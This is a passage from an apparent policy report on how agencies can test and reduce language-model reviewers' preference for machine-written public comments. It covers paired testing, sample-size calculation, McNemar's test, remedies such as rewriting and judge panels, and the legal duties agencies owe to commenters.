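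Without a checker, an agency may use another model as the reviewer. Karp and colleagues show that this can go badly. They gave three models the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the judgments. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

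| Judgment written by | Legal provisions: examiners / GPT-4o | Analysis of facts: examiners / GPT-4o | Language: examiners / GPT-4o | Total: examiners / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik (a small Polish model) | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o and the examiners nearly agreed about the language of the two stronger judgments, but not about the use of legal provisions. The examiners gave no points for that, because the judgments misapplied some provisions and cited others that don't exist. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 points. It also put the best and worst judgments only 5 points apart, while the examiners put them 29 apart.

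The experiment covers only one judge and three texts about one case, and newer models may do better. The examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which could have made their marking harsher, though they said the errors were too serious for this to matter. Karp and colleagues didn't have GPT-4o mark any human candidates, so its marks are evidence of leniency rather than AI-to-AI bias.

Leniency can still favor an AI draft. If an agency asked a lenient model to score the draft and the association's text separately, both scores would rise. But if the agency asks only whether anything is wrong with its own draft, the model will find little and the draft will pass. Human reviewers may not catch the errors quickly either. The Polish judgments looked professionally written and initially seemed legally sound even to the examiners. The examiners found the errors by reading closely, and a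 plan built around 20-minute drafts may not leave time for that.

### When the rule is about AI

When a model reviews rules about AI, it may also favor AI as a subject, whoever wrote the text. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested this by asking 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This can't establish a bias on its own, since nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list. The prompts also asked for the best options at the moment, which may have encouraged the models to name AI.

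Their other experiments compared the models' estimates with official records. The models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11.0% and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the estimates rose by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programs had awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programs. The bias was in the same direction for all 11 models in both the pay and the degree estimates.

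None of these experiments compared human and machine writing, and none involved regulation. A model with this bias would not necessarily oppose rules on AI. If an agency proposed that 1,000 hospitals each hire a specialist to monitor diagnostic AI, at a true salary of $150,000, the pay would total $150 million a year. After allowing for the real difference in pay, the job-title experiment implies an overestimate of about 7%, which would add $11 million to the rule's apparent cost. But a model that overestimates how fast hospitals will adopt AI might also overestimate how many patients the rule would protect, making the rule look more valuable.

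An agency's tool might also treat human-written and AI-written comments on the solvent rule alike but underrate comments that criticize diagnostic AI. The agency would not detect this bias by testing the tool only on the solvent docket.

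## Testing an agency's tool before and during use

An agency can measure its tool's preferences with a paired test, in which the tool reads versions of a comment that make the same points but were written by different people or language models. The procedure below adapts methods from experiments on résumés and comment summaries, and uses a few hundred comments from a closed docket.

### Choosing comments and listing their claims

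The safest source of comments written without chatbots is a docket that closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. However, the model's training data may include those comments and the final rule in which the agency responded to them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by building new résumés from current job advertisements. An agency could ask a few dozen people to comment on a current proposal without using AI, and check whether the tool gives similar results on their comments and the old ones.

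Staff should draw the sample at random from groups that cover short and long comments, both substantive and not. Kim and colleagues sampled this way, but one docket contained so many near-copies that they got only 102 of the 120 comments they wanted. One letter per campaign is enough. Extra borderline comments also help, because their labels are the ones a small preference is most likely to change. Staff then need to weight the results to match the docket's actual mix of comments before quoting an overall figure.

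Agencies should remove names, jobs and other personal details from comments, since these can affect how a model treats a comment. Software can't do this reliably. Kim and colleagues planned to check 10% to 15% of their automated redactions by hand, but found so many mistakes that they checked every comment.

Two people who know the proposal then list each comment's claims and settle any differences. A claim is a single fact, objection, alternative or request. The owner of the small plant might make three: the cost estimate leaves out new tank seals, replacing them takes two years, and small plants should get 24 months to comply. The two people also record whether the comment supports the proposal and whether it is substantive. These answers apply to every version of the comment because all versions make the same claims.

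### Writing the matched versions

Each comment needs at least four versions.

| Version | Writer | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The commenter | Baseline |
| Human edit | A skilled editor working without AI | Shows the effect of better writing alone |
| Own-model rewrite | The model that runs the agency's tool | Shows any extra credit for the tool's own prose |
| Outside rewrite | Another vendor's model | Shows the effect of machine prose in general |

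The editor and both models get the same instructions: keep every claim, add none, keep the commenter's position, stay within 10% of the original's length, and use plain text without headings or bullets. Xu and colleagues controlled length more loosely, asking for summaries of 32 to 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human-written summaries.

Real commenters don't work under these limits, so their AI-written letters may be longer and better formatted. To also measure the total advantage of using a chatbot, an agency can add a version made with an ordinary request, such as "improve this comment", and report that result separately.

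The human-edited version would take the most work, about 157 hours for 470 comments at 20 minutes each. But without it, the agency couldn't tell a preference for machine prose from a preference for clear, confident prose. Several editors should share the work so the result doesn't depend on one person's style.

Two people who don't know which version is which then compare every rewrite with the list of claims. They mark each claim as kept, weakened or lost, and note anything the rewrite adds. If nobody can repair a faulty rewrite, staff should drop all versions of that comment, so that every comparison uses the same comments.

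The test also needs some comments for which the tool's answer *should* change. Castleman and colleagues added or removed qualifications in some résumés so that one candidate in each pair was plainly better. Staff can similarly delete the only substantive claim from a comment and see whether the tool changes its label. A tool that marks everything "substantive" would fail this check, even though it would show no gap between human and machine prose.

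### Running the tool and recording the results

The test should use the agency's real prompts, software and settings, on a separate copy of the system so that test comments never enter the public docket. Staff submit the versions in random order, with neutral filenames and no mention of who wrote them. No session should contain two versions of the same comment unless the tool normally compares texts side by side. If it does, staff should submit each pair in both orders.

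Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to get steadier results, because that changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure. Kim and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so an agency that uses another setting can't assume that its tool would behave as those models did.

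To test ranking, staff can prepare four batches that each contain every comment once. They rotate the versions, so that each comment appears in a different version in each batch, such as the original in one and the human edit in another. Within each batch, the tool then ranks human and machine prose against each other, as it would in a real docket.

| Task | What to record for each version | What to compare |
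|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Whether the tool marks it substantive, and which passage it cites | Share marked substantive |
| Ranking | Its place in the batch, and whether it makes the cutoff for close reading | Average place, and share above the cutoff |
| Grouping | The themes that the tool assigns | Share of the comment's themes found |
| Summarizing | Which listed claims the summary keeps, weakens, loses or adds | Share of claims kept |
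| Tone and position | Whether the summary sounds friendlier or more hostile than the comment, or changes its position | Share misrepresented |

Counting claims is better than relying on an automatic similarity score. The score Kim and colleagues used measures whether a summary covers the same topics as the comment, but not whether it states the claims correctly. Their automatic measure of tone was the least reliable of their four measures. When they ran 20 comments five times each, its reliability was 0.695 (1 is perfect), just below the minimum of 0.70 they had set in advance. People should therefore rate tone, without knowing which version they are reading about.

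Staff should also run the original comments through the tool twice. If the tool changes its label on 8% of them the second time, many of the differences between its labels for the human and machine versions will also be due to chance.

### Which comparison isolates which preference

The human edit against the original shows how much the tool rewards better writing. Other comparisons isolate the four preferences:

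- **AI-to-AI bias:** compare the outside rewrite with the human edit. Both have had the benefit of editing, and the tool's model wrote neither.
- **Own-model premium:** compare the own-model rewrite with the outside rewrite, then subtract the same difference as measured by a judge from a third vendor.
- **Family preference:** add a rewrite by a different model from the tool's vendor, compare it with the outside rewrite, and make the same subtraction.
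- **Label effect:** submit identical text with and without a sentence saying that the commenter used AI.

Subtracting the difference shown by a model that wrote neither set of rewrites removes the general appeal of each model's writing from the estimate of self-preference. Suppose the agency's tool marks 62% of its own model's rewrites as substantive and 58% of the outside rewrites. A third vendor's model, given the same prompt, marks 60% and 57%. The tool's difference is 4 percentage points and the third vendor's is 3, so the tool's estimated self-preference is 1 point.

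If the vendor won't say which model its tool uses, the agency can't tell which rewrite came from that model, so it can't measure how much the tool favors its own model's rewrites. It can still look for AI-to-AI bias by comparing how the tool rates rewrites from several vendors' models with how it rates the human edit.

### How many comments the test needs

For a yes-or-no result such as "substantive", only the comments that the tool treats differently provide evidence of a preference. If it accepts both versions or rejects both, that comment doesn't favor either side. The number of comments needed therefore depends on how often the two labels differ and how unevenly the differences fall:

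n = ((z₁ × √d + z₂ × √(d − g²)) / g)²

- n is the number of comments, each in two versions.
- d is the share of comments for which the two versions get different labels.
- g is the gap that the agency wants to be able to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would report a gap 5% of the time if none existed.
- z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g.

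Suppose the tool accepts only the machine version for 10% of comments and only the human version for 5%. Then d is 0.15 and g is 0.05. The top of the fraction is 1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384, or about 1.08. Dividing by 0.05 gives 21.6, and squaring the unrounded figure gives 469, so the agency needs about 470 comments.

| Gap to detect | Comments needed if 15% get different labels | Comments needed if 30% do |
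|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 116 | 234 |
| 5 points | 469 | 940 |
| 3 points | 1,306 | 2,614 |

A pilot with 50 to 100 comments can give a rough value for d. *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for the statistics program Stata, explains the formula. PAMLj's *Paired Samples Proportions* gives it in a few lines of code, with a worked example that staff can use to check their own arithmetic. With shares of 32% and 8% and 90% power, they should get 69 pairs.

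Using matched versions of the same comments greatly reduces the number the agency needs to test. If it compared human comments with unrelated machine-written ones, and the acceptance rates were 50% and 55%, it would need about 1,560 of each to detect the difference.

Some sample-size calculators make it easy to arrive at half the number of pairs a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an example that requires 1,028 pairs. Three of five common formulas and tools led to 515 if the user took the number for two separate groups and then applied a standard adjustment for pairing. The tools correctly reported the size of one group, but the adjustment assumed a different quantity.

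The 470 comments are enough for one comparison. If an agency plans four and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, it can test each at 1.25%, which raises the number to about 670. Detecting the own-model premium takes even more, because the premium is a difference between two differences. If the tool and the outside judge each label 15% of pairs differently, independently of each other, detecting a 5-point premium takes about 940 comments, and a 2-point premium takes nearly 6,000. Most agencies could therefore rule out a large own-model premium but not a small one.

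### Reading the result with McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to analyze paired yes-or-no results. Here is an invented result for 470 comments:

| | Human edit marked substantive | Human edit not marked |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside rewrite marked substantive** | 250 | 47 |
| **Outside rewrite not marked** | 24 | 149 |

The tool accepted 297 of the outside rewrites (63.2%) and 274 of the human edits (58.3%), a gap of 4.9 points. The test uses only the 47 comments for which it accepted just the machine version and the 24 for which it accepted just the human one. If the tool had no preference, these 71 should split about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

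(47 − 24)² / (47 + 24) = 529 / 71 = 7.45

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6 times in 1,000 (p = 0.006). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 8.4 points, so the result is good evidence of a preference, but its size is uncertain.

If the split had been 40 to 31, the statistic would have been 1.14, which is not significant. That wouldn't show that the tool was neutral, because the gap would have been 1.9 points with an interval from about −1.6 to 5.4, so a 5-point preference would still be possible. An agency should decide before the test how large a gap it would tolerate, and call the tool acceptable only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

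Statistical software offers several versions of McNemar's test, and when few pairs differ, the choice of version can change whether a result is statistically significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The plain version gave p = 0.033 and the exact version gave 0.053. They recommend the plain version or a variant called mid-p, which gave 0.035, because the exact version misses too many real differences. Staff should choose one before they see the results.

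The 71 comments also show what kind of mistake the tool makes. Suppose staff had judged 35 of the 47 comments substantive before the test. In those cases, the tool missed a real point when a person wrote it. In the other 12, it credited the machine version with a substantive point that neither version made. The first mistake is worse because it may lead the agency to leave a significant comment unanswered.

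### Why repeated runs add little

An agency could get 470 results more cheaply by running 47 comments ten times each, but these would provide less evidence than results from 470 separate comments. If one comment's machine version happens to contain a phrase that the tool favors, the tool may choose that version all ten times. The extra runs measure the tool's reaction to that comment more precisely but provide no evidence about other comments.

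*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, used 36 tasks with 13 runs each, for 468 results per model. Results from the same task were so similar that the 468 provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent results, depending on the model and the measure.

Repeated runs still help if the tool often changes its answer. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item and then calculating the uncertainty across items. In one example, two runs per item reduce the variance of the result by a third and four by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, handles repeated runs by resampling whole groups of results.

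Comments from the same docket can resemble one another. In one of Kotawala's comparisons of two models, 432 exam questions would have been enough if the questions were independent. But most of the gap between the models came from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the number to 13,621. A preference for machine prose might likewise appear mainly in personal stories or technical objections. A test is more likely to reveal this if it draws on several dockets and reports each type of comment separately.

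Adding models can also help more than adding runs. The agency's tool may score one outside model's style unusually high or low, and testing more comments from that model would not remove the effect. With 100 comments from each of five vendors' models, the agency could see whether the tool favors machine prose in general or only one model's style. Żatuchin calculated that, for measuring an average own-model premium, increasing the number of models from five to eight helped about as much as running 15 times as many trials.

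### Retesting when the model changes

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of prompts and settings. Models from the same vendor have differed in whether they favor their own text, so an agency should rerun the test before it adopts an updated model. It should also rerun the test whenever it changes the prompt or the software around the model, and on a regular schedule if the vendor can update the model without notice.

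The agency can reuse the same comments and rewrites for each retest, which saves most of the cost. But it needs new rewrites from current models, because commenters will be using those models, and some new comments in case the old ones have entered a model's training data.

To find out whether an update changed the tool's preference, staff should compare the old and new results comment by comment. If the gap was 3 points and not significant before the update, but 5 points and significant afterward, that doesn't establish a change, since the 2-point difference may be due to chance.

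Frequent retesting also produces false alarms. If an agency ran 12 independent monthly tests on a neutral tool at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of getting at least one significant result. Statisticians have stricter thresholds that remain valid however often someone checks the results. In Kotawala's analysis of one large benchmark, such a threshold roughly doubled the number of questions needed. A less demanding plan would be to test the tool on about 120 comments each month, which is enough to detect a 10-point gap if 15% of pairs get different labels. The agency would then repeat the full test after an update or a worrying monthly result.

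### How a test can mislead

**Rewrites can add arguments.** When Castleman and colleagues checked 80 pairs of model-written résumés, they removed 4 for minor errors, such as a skill that changed in the summary but nowhere else. If a similar share of rewrites in a test on comments, 5%, turned an unsupported complaint into a real objection, a fair tool could show a 5-point gap between the originals and the rewrites. People therefore need to check every rewrite instead of a sample.

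Having a model decide which claims survived would be much quicker, but the model might share the preference that the test is meant to measure. Suppose the human and machine versions each weaken 10% of the claims, and the model catches every weakened claim in the human versions but only half of those in the machine versions. It would report 10% for the human versions and 5% for the machine ones, making the machine versions look more faithful. A model can still help by pointing to the passage where each claim should appear, as long as people decide whether the claim survived.

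**A high accuracy score can hide a missing theme.** If a tool assigns the right theme to 960 of 1,000 comments, it is 96% accurate, but the 40 mistakes could include all 12 comments about tank seals. The agency would then never see that theme. The British tool Consult had a similar problem with responses that didn't fit its list of themes. Staff should calculate accuracy for each theme separately and list every claim that appears in a comment but in none of the summaries.

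## Reducing the preference and its effects

An agency whose tool favors machine-written comments can change the text the model reads, how it asks the model for a judgment, or how much people check the model's work. Researchers have tested some of these remedies against self-preference and family preference and usually found a partial reduction. Those experiments did not measure AI-to-AI bias, so an agency can't use their figures to estimate how much the remedies would reduce a general preference for machine-written prose.

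### Rewriting every comment in one style

If a judge is reacting to style, a second model can rewrite all the comments in the same style before the judge reads them. *Beyond the Surface* tested this on answers to 500 everyday requests. Two models answered each request and then judged the pair. DeepSeek-V3, which had written neither answer, rewrote both in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, and the models judged again. Self-preference was measured as the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which outside models chose that answer. Four of the results are below.

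| Judge | New style | Self-preference before (points) | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

The first row is the most convincing. The drop for the largest Qwen model is about four answers in 500, which could easily be chance.

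Rewriting might also reduce family preference. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as text from other families. When they controlled for predictability, the estimated family preference fell by 61%. This is a correlation, but having an outside model rewrite both texts should make them more alike in predictability. It should also weaken AI-to-AI bias, since no comment would still be in human prose.

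Rewriting letters with a model removes the commenter's own voice and sometimes part of the evidence. A plant owner might write, "My father ran these tanks for thirty years, and I can hear when a seal is going." A model could turn that into "Experienced operators can detect seal failure by sound," which leaves out who knows this and how they know it. Letters that a model wrote would probably change less, so rewriting would mostly harm people who wrote without help. Models have also reversed a writer's meaning when asked only to correct grammar. An agency that scores rewritten copies should therefore give staff the original letters.

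Removing headings, bullets and bold type is much safer, because software can do it without changing a word. *Judging the Judges* recommends making formatting uniform before a model compares texts, or telling the model to ignore it. This would remove only the part of a preference that comes from formatting, and staff would have to keep any table that contains data.

### Hiding which model wrote a text

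Small changes to wording can also reduce self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. Each model then chose between its own answer and a rival's. They focused on cases where the model's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, so that choosing its own was always a mistake.

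An outside model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. In a follow-up with four more judges, this raised the share of correct choices by 3 to 7 percentage points when the judge's own answer was wrong. Mistral Small, for example, went from 27% to 34%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. When the cases where the judge's own answer was right are included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, by at most 2.8 points.

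Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to the judges being less able to recognize their own text. But in the four follow-up judges, recognition fell by only 1 to 3 points overall. Unusual synonyms also make a text less predictable, which could lower a judge's rating whether or not the judge recognizes the text as its own.

A more thorough disguise increased self-preference instead. The judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in its own style. With the difference in style gone, it apparently relied more on which answer it agreed with. In *Beyond the Surface*, self-preference fell when a third model rewrote both answers. The tasks also differed, so the choice of rewriter may not explain the different results, but an agency that rewrites comments would be wise not to use its judge model for the rewriting.

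Swapping synonyms is poorly suited to dockets. The agency doesn't know which comments its own model wrote, so it would have to alter all of them, and Mahbub and Feng did not test altering both texts. Ordinary words can also have legal meanings in a rule, so replacing "may" with "can", or "facility" with "plant", might change what a commenter is asking for. An agency couldn't check altered comments the way Mahbub and Feng checked restyled computer code, by running each new version and discarding the 2% that behaved differently.

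### Changing the question or correcting the answer

An agency can ask the judge for more specific judgments instead of altering the comments. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five criteria won. The idea is that a familiar style has less influence when the judge must answer a narrow question. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across four models that strongly favored their own text, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers.

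Most of that average reduction comes from LongCat Flash, whose self-preference fell by 70%, from 31 points to about 9. The other three must therefore have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. The method needs no training, but each judgment takes more computation. An agency would also want different questions, such as which letter states a fact that the proposal leaves out.

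Asking a judge to reason step by step before deciding is simpler, but its effect varies by preference. In *Judging the Judges*, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown from 68 points to 49. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

*A CALLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead corrects the judge's answers afterward, using pairs of texts for which people have already recorded a preference. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that the machine-written text is better in each of 200 pairs, but people prefer it in only 90. The correction lowers the judge's confidence to 45% for pairs of that kind, so the judge now picks the human text. That alone would make it pick the human text in all 200 pairs, including the 90 where people prefer the machine-written one, so the method also looks for finer patterns in the texts and in the judge's confidence.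 It can find these without anyone specifying the biases in advance.

The researchers tested the method on five collections of human preferences, with one of Meta's models as the judge. They measured the gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices. The median reduction was 46% for errors connected with the judge's own model family, 60% for length and 64% for position. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which biases to correct reduced the errors further.

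The main burden is human labeling. After correction, the remaining family error was 2.6 on the researchers' scale in a collection of 53,800 pairs, but 11.9 in one of 709. The collections differed in other ways, but small ones clearly gave worse results. At five minutes per comment, or ten per pair, staff would need about 118 hours to label 709 pairs and almost 1,700 hours to label 10,000.

This method could in principle correct AI-to-AI bias, and the matched versions from a paired test could serve as the labeled pairs. The labels should record which comments are substantive rather than which ones people prefer. The published method handles only choices between two texts, while many comment tools label one comment at a time. It might also do little to correct bias on kinds of comments that are rare or missing in the labeled pairs.

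Developers can also change the judge's training. In *Beyond the Surface*, training a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations reduced the Llama model's self-preference from 10.5 points to 2.1 and the Qwen model's from 2.1 to 1.1. Few agencies could do this with a commercial model. This training might also make different models' preferences more alike, which would not help someone who wrote without AI.

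### Using another vendor's model, or several

Changing vendors removes the own-model premium for people who write with the agency's current model, but not any preference that both vendors' models share. In the invented matrix used earlier, replacing Judge A with Judge B lowers the share of trials in which the tool picks Model A's text over human text from 80% to 78%. If people would pick that text half the time, the excess falls only from 30 percentage points to 28.

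The new judge also gives a premium to its own model's text, so the advantage moves to that vendor's customers. A panel of judges spreads the advantage across vendors. If Judges A, B and C vote with equal weight, each model's text gets only a third of its own judge's premium. But the panel would still pick Model A's text 78% of the time, and people who wrote without a model would get no premium from any judge.

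The makeup of a panel can change many close decisions. Awuni and colleagues estimated that judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 points more support, on average, than other judges did. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two texts reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of four families in 18.5% of cases. Family preference doesn't explain all of these differences, since removing a family from the balanced panel also changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes. Researchers can exclude a judge that shares a family with a text in a laboratory test, but an agency usually can't because it doesn't know which model a commenter used. A balanced panel is therefore the practical choice.

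More judges add less information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per question. The models tended to make mistakes on the same questions. A standard formula converts that overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

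independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more than about 2.6 votes.

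Kohli found that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An agency can't be sure of picking the best model in advance, so a panel may still protect it from a bad choice. But more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

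These questions tested reasoning rather than taste in prose, and people often disagreed about the answers. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as proof of fairness.

### Ranking claims instead of letters

In claim-first review, a model extracts each fact, objection, alternative and request from a comment, along with the passage that supports it. Software then groups matching claims, and the tool or the staff rank the claims without seeing the letters. If one owner writes three rambling pages and another submits a polished chatbot letter, both can produce the same entry, "The cost estimate omits new tank seals." The ranking model therefore can't reward the second owner's prose or react to headings, length or a statement about AI use.

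Ranking claims rather than letters also prevents a long letter from gaining an advantage by raising many minor points. Ranking letters by their number of claims would restore that advantage and favor letters written by models, which tend to comment on nearly every provision.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which models judging sets of ready-made sentences showed almost no self-preference after adjustments. However, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Removing a model's prose therefore doesn't make its content anonymous, and a ranking model may still favor objections it would have raised itself.

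The extractor can be biased too. It might, for example, find 95% of the claims in machine-written letters but only 85% of those in human-written ones, because hesitant or disorganized passages are harder to recognize as claims. Even a neutral ranking would inherit that gap. The losses would mostly affect unusual points. At these rates, the extractor has a 15% chance of missing a claim made by only one person, but a 0.3% chance (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15) of missing one that three people make independently.

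Running a second vendor's extractor and keeping everything either one finds would recover some of these claims. Both would miss a given human claim about 2% of the time if their misses were unrelated, or about 7% if their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. Staff could estimate the real rate by listing the claims in a sample of letters themselves before looking at the extractors' lists.

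Staff should also be able to check every entry against the commenter's quoted words, because the extractor can miss or soften a claim.

### Deciding which comments people read

By reading a random sample, staff can find mistakes whatever their cause, including a preference that every model shares. Suppose a tool sets aside 8,000 comments as non-substantive, and 1% of them (80) contain a point that the agency may have to answer. If staff read 300 of the 8,000 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 80. Reading 300 comments takes 25 hours at five minutes each. If staff find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

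The sample measures how often the tool fails, but it will probably miss any particular comment that the tool misfiled. If only one of the 8,000 letters mentions tank seals, staff have less than a 4% chance of drawing it. If staff find a few mistakes, the agency should therefore fix the tool and run it again on all 8,000 letters, rather than just move those few to the other pile.

Najera and colleagues propose a more targeted approach, in which several models label every comment and people read the ones on which the models disagree. This works well for comments that can reasonably be read in more than one way. The workload depends on what counts as disagreement. When their four models chose from the experts' list of themes, they disagreed in some way on 883 of 1,260 comments, which would take about 74 hours to read. Reviewing only the comments that were given three or more different themes,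 or on which the models disagreed about support and opposition, would reduce this to 266 comments and about 22 hours of reading.

The models should label the comments separately. When Najera and colleagues showed each model the others' labels for 40 comments, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed nine labels, and Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium each changed 17. Showing models one another's labels may hide some of the disagreement that people were supposed to review.

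Disagreement between models can reveal that one of them favors its own writing, because other vendors' models wouldn't share that preference. It won't reveal a bias that all the models share, so staff should also spend part of their time reviewing a random sample of comments on which the models agreed.

Neither method helps much if reviewers accept the tool's answer. Someone who reads "the commenter requests more time" before opening the letter may interpret the letter that way. The human reader in the 40-comment study also changed many labels after seeing the models' versions. Reviewers can record their own answer before looking at the summary. An agency could also check for deference by removing a claim from each of 20 test summaries and counting how many omissions reviewers notice.

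### Disclosure labels and detectors

Asking commenters to disclose AI use may help an agency understand its docket, but showing the judge model these disclosures can create a new bias, since a label alone can raise or lower a score. The agency can keep disclosures in the public file but remove them, along with authors' names and filenames, from the copy the model reads. The letter itself may still contain clues to AI use.

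Discarding comments that a detector flags would be a much worse remedy. In a docket with few machine-written comments, more than half of the flags can be mistakes, and even a correct flag doesn't show why the person used a model. A farmworker may have dictated a comment in Spanish and asked a chatbot to translate it, and someone who can't type for long because of a disability may have used one to turn short notes into a letter. Both may have firsthand knowledge that no other commenter has. Giving flagged comments a lower score would penalize the same people, but less visibly.

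The policy would also be easy to evade. An organized campaign can try several models and edit their output until a detector no longer flags it, while an individual who used a chatbot once probably won't know there is anything to evade.

### Matching remedies to preferences

The percentages below come from experiments on other kinds of text. Entries without a figure are inferences from how each remedy works.

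| Remedy | AI-to-AI bias | Own-model premium | Family preference | Label effect | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing formatting | Removes the part due to formatting | Same | Same | None | Lost tables or emphasis |
| Rewriting all comments with an outside model | May reduce it | Self-preference fell 30% to 61% | May reduce it | None, unless the rewrite drops the disclosure | Lost voice and altered claims |
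| Swapping synonyms | Unclear | Small reduction | Unclear | None | Changed legal meaning |
| Asking several narrow questions | Unclear | Self-preference fell 31.5% on average, mostly in one model | Unclear | Unclear | More computing |
| Correcting answers with human labels | Possible with suitable labels | Possible | Median error fell 46% | Possible | Hundreds or thousands of labeled pairs |
| Changing vendors | Little or none | Removes the old one, adds the new vendor's | Same | Depends on the model | A new round of testing |
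| Balanced panel | Little or none | Spreads it across vendors | Spreads it across vendors | May partly cancel out | Several times the computing |
| Ranking claims | Removes the part due to prose, except in extraction | Same, but agreement remains | Same, but agreement remains | Removes it from ranking | Missed or softened claims |
| Reading a random sample | Can reveal resulting mistakes | Same | Same | Same | Staff time; rarely finds a unique comment |
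| Reading comments on which models disagree | Misses what all models share | Can reveal it | Can reveal it with several families | Can reveal it if models react differently | Staff time |
| Hiding disclosures and filenames | None | None | None | Removes it, apart from clues in the text | Little |
| Discarding flagged comments | Removes some machine-written comments from the comparison | Same | Same | None | Excludes people, including some who used no AI |

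## What an agency must record and defend in court

A court reviewing a rule checks whether the agency considered the relevant comments, answered the significant ones and explained its decision. A model's preference for machine-written prose therefore matters legally mainly when it leads the agency to miss or misstate a point. No court appears to have decided a case about a rule whose comments a language model reviewed, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about staff summaries and mathematical models.

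### The duties a skewed review could breach

An agency's first duty is to consider what people submit. Section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), lets interested persons submit "data, views, or arguments" and requires agencies to consider "the relevant matter presented" before adopting a rule. The statute doesn't specify how officials must read these submissions, and they have long relied on staff summaries. But in *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1984), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to rules, warned that depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis apply that warning to summaries by language models in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, though they concede its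 reach is unclear.

An agency must also consider and respond to significant comments under *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision cited in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit described significant comments as those that raise a relevant point and would require a change to the rule if the agency accepted them.

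Finally, the agency has to give good reasons, because the APA directs courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" action. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Court listed several failings that make a rule arbitrary, including ignoring an important aspect of the problem and giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The agency could easily make the first mistake if a tool loses the only letter about tank seals, and it could make the second if the tool misreports the letter's claims.

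### When a preference would matter

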